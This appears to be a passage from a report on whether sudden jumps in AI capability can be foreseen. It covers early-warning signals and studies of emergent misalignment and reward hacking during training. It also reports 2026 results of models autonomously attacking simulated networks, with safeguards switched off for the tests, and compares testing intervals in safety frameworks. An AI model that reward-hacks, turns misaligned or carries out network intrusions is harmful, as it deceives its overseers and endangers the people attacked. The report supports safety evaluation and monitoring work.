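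Theory has done better with grokking. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained it as a competition between memorising and a general method, and so correctly predicted two new transitions, though only in small networks. In "ungrokking", a network that has already grokked goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the late improvement stops partway.

Critical slowing down, one of the eight catastrophe flags, is attractive because an observer can look for it without knowing the mechanism. Besides the slower recovery and larger fluctuations familiar from the cusp model, *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) lists a stronger correlation between one measurement and the next. Suppose a quantity keeps a share φ of any disturbance from one checkpoint to the next, while random noise with variance σ² pushes it about. The correlation between neighbouring measurements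 is then φ, and the quantity's variance is

σ²/(1 − φ²).

| φ | Checkpoints until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3σ² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3σ² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50σ² |

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived a warning of this kind for network training. The warning uses a quantity modelled on heat capacity, which in physics can rise sharply near a transition. It applies to second-order transitions, in which the new state grows continuously out of the old one, as magnetism does when hot iron cools below a certain temperature.

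Other sudden changes would give no such warning. In Saxe and colleagues' equation, a disturbance to a tiny pattern grows at the rate 2*s*/τ throughout the plateau, so the network responds to disturbances the same way just before the steep rise as at the start. The ideal learner of singular learning theory can also switch solutions while the old one is still stable. A higher learning rate could cause false alarms, because it makes the weights fluctuate more whether or not a transition is near.

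A detector may also fail when researchers move it to a new setting. In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that detect approaching changes in systems such as dryland vegetation. When they swapped the sources of the training and test data, the networks' performance often changed dramatically. An AI developer would face a similar problem when using a detector that had learned from small training runs to monitor a much larger one.

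### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

The most relevant transition researchers have measured so far is in a model's conduct rather than its abilities. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave in ways its developers do not want, even on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Turner and colleagues (2025) studied it with a very small form of fine-tuning, rank-1 LoRA, which leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds a correction:

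*W* + *b**a*ᵀ.

Here *a* is a list of numbers that determines which internal activity triggers the correction, and *b* is a list that determines the direction in which the correction pushes the network's activity. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights, but *a* and *b* together contain only 10,000 numbers, so researchers can follow the whole change through training.

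Turner and colleagues found that the direction for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps in models of several families and sizes. They saw the transition in the fine-tuned parameters and in how misaligned the models became when the researchers scaled the change made by fine-tuning.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied such transitions as physicists would, by defining order parameters, which are quantities that take different values before and after a transition. They compared the change in behaviour with the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights at each training step. The gradient norm peaked well before the behaviour changed, so *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* describes the peak as an early-warning signal.

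A developer could program a fine-tuning run to pause at such a peak, then test the model before continuing. A short warning would be enough, because a computer can stop the run at once. But a gradient peak doesn't identify which behaviour is about to change. In these experiments, the researchers already suspected how the training examples would affect the model. In ordinary training, an unusual batch of text can also raise the gradient norm, so a developer would need to know how many peaks occur without a later change in behaviour.

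Signals tied to a particular kind of failure are more informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes "persona features", patterns of internal activity that predict whether a fine-tuned model will show emergent misalignment, and other signals that researchers can measure before fine-tuning begins. It also covers a detector of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards while the quality of its work falls. Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted later reward hacking from signs such as falling diversity in a model's answers. Their detector scored 0.82, meaning that it gives a case that leads to reward hacking a higher risk than one that does not 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for deciding where to look, but the detector would produce many false alarms if reward hacking were rare.

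### Hacking in 2026

The first large jump of the year came in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only selected organisations access because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

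Most of the tests measured exploit development, which means turning a known weakness in software into a working attack. Epoch AI was less certain about finding new weaknesses. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million of free model use for this work, so the organisations may have found more because they searched harder. In curl, heavily audited software that people had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

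Models thus seem to have become good at finding weaknesses before they became good at exploiting them. This order is not true by definition, because many of the exploit tests describe the weakness, so the model does not have to find it. In hindsight, the first skill looks like a warning of the second. But Epoch AI did not use it to make a forecast, and it would not have shown when the second skill would arrive.

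Partial scores gave a clearer sign. The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed it but averaged 16.

Suppose all the steps are equally hard and each attempt ends at the first failure. A model that succeeds at each step with probability *p* will complete this many steps on average:

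*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³².

An average of 16 steps implies a success rate per step of *p* = 0.953 and a 22% chance of completing the whole attack. An average of 22 implies *p* = 0.976 and a 46% chance. Halving the failure rate at each step therefore doubles the chance of completing the attack. On these assumptions, Opus 4.6 should have completed about two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview four or five. The later steps were probably harder than the early ones, or the models were a little unlucky. Either way, an average of 16 steps was a reason to expect complete attacks soon, even though the headline score was zero. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also identifies Opus 4.6, which came two months before Mythos Preview, as a notable jump.

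The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos soon completed both of the institute's ranges. The institute built harder ones, and in December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that this range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in.

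OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed in all 12 less than one time in twenty.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the test conditions:

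- The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- The models had no access to the internet and received no human help.
- A mistake in the set-up gave them more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login details. They therefore started as if an attacker already had a foothold.
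- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

The results show a capability jump between models that OpenAI released within months of each other, but they do not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company. The institute also observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. That could be a change in kind, as a stage theory would require, or a gradual improvement in research skill that became visible once completing a range depended on it.

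### Did partial scores show the second jump coming?

Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, which counts only complete attacks, so the score does not show how far Sol got. Sol had already scored above zero on other tests. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, compares the two models on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In FrontierCyber the models look for unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, and in CyScenarioBench they carry out whole attacks.

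| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy, finished runs | 0% | 100% |

Epoch AI's June review lists earlier CyScenarioBench scores of about 17% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29% for Claude Mythos Preview and 37% for Claude Mythos 5. So by the summer some models could already complete whole attacks in simulated settings, and anyone following this test would have expected further progress. But nobody could have predicted the rise from 0% to 100% on Zero Energy from earlier scores, because the range was new and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew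 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Sol did slightly better on FrontierCyber's hard problems than on its easy ones, which also makes it doubtful that difficulty ratings could serve as stages. If the ratings had matched the order in which models gain abilities, Sol's scores should have fallen as difficulty rose.

Cost and time can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Success rates alone would not show this difference, which affects how many attacks a person could afford.

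The AI Security Institute had also extrapolated the growth in the length of hacking tasks that models could complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Extrapolation correctly predicted rapid improvement but underestimated its pace. A company that relied on such a trend would have needed several months of margin to be ready for Mythos Preview.

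A jump in a leading model can also warn defenders to fix their software before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading models in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. The institute later measured a narrower gap, and it cautions that the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

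### How often to test, and how much margin to leave

Even if nobody can predict a jump, a developer can test often enough to catch one early. The first company safety frameworks set testing intervals in terms of effective compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for tests at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to allow for progress in fine-tuning.

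Anthropic added a safety margin. Its tests were supposed to raise the alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level just after one test, and the developer finds out only at the next. With a sixfold margin and effective compute growing tenfold a year, the choice of interval makes a large difference:

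| Tests at every | Growth left after the late alarm | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold increase | 3 times | 5.7 months |
| Fourfold increase | 1.5 times | 2.1 months |
| Sixfold increase | None | None |

These figures assume that ability rises steadily with effective compute, but Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. At tenfold growth a year, seven months of progress corresponds to a 3.8-fold increase in effective compute. A jump of this size, on top of a fourfold increase since the last test, would give a model the ability expected after a 15-fold increase, far beyond a sixfold margin. Even with tests at every doubling, the total would be 7.7-fold and still exceed the margin. A three-month jump, like GPT-5.5's, would fit within the margin if tests came at every doubling (3.6-fold) but not at every fourfold increase (7.1-fold). The conversion from months to compute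 is rough, but it shows that a margin has to cover unexpected jumps as well as ordinary growth between tests.

OpenAI used a different kind of margin for GPT-6 Astra. Under its current framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and it scaled up its tests of safeguards and security controls. A developer who acts at that point doesn't have to forecast when a model will cross the threshold, but still needs tests hard enough to reveal the ability. OpenAI also requires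 a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use it internally, because a model can cause harm inside a company before any release.

The case of Mythos Preview supports frequent testing. Epoch AI distinguishes between an early version, taken from an internal checkpoint, and the version that outside organisations received in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and the April version was much stronger, so a developer that had tested only the early one would have underestimated the model it released. Tests at more checkpoints can also show whether an ability arrived gradually or all at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that if an ability can appear after a little more training, a good result at one checkpoint offers limited assurance about the finished model.

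Frequent testing has practical limits. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. At the typical speed of GPT-6 Astra, twelve consecutive runs would take about three weeks, though a laboratory can run several at once. Developers could use quicker tests with partial scores at most checkpoints and save the full ranges for models whose partial scores have started to rise.

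Biology is harder to test. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because a laboratory can't let anyone finish a biological weapon to see whether the model's help was enough, whereas it can let a model attack a simulated network from beginning to end. It has to test separate parts of the work and judge what they add up to. In a project with many steps, as in the long answers that Schaeffer and colleagues marked, a small gain at each step can greatly raise the chance of complete success. A modest improvement on the partial tests could therefore accompany a large increase in danger, so a developer would have to set its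 warning threshold well below the scores that look dangerous.

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability from forming. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and the ability was difficult to bring out later through fine-tuning. Filtering would be harder for hacking, which draws heavily on programming skill that developers want their models to have.
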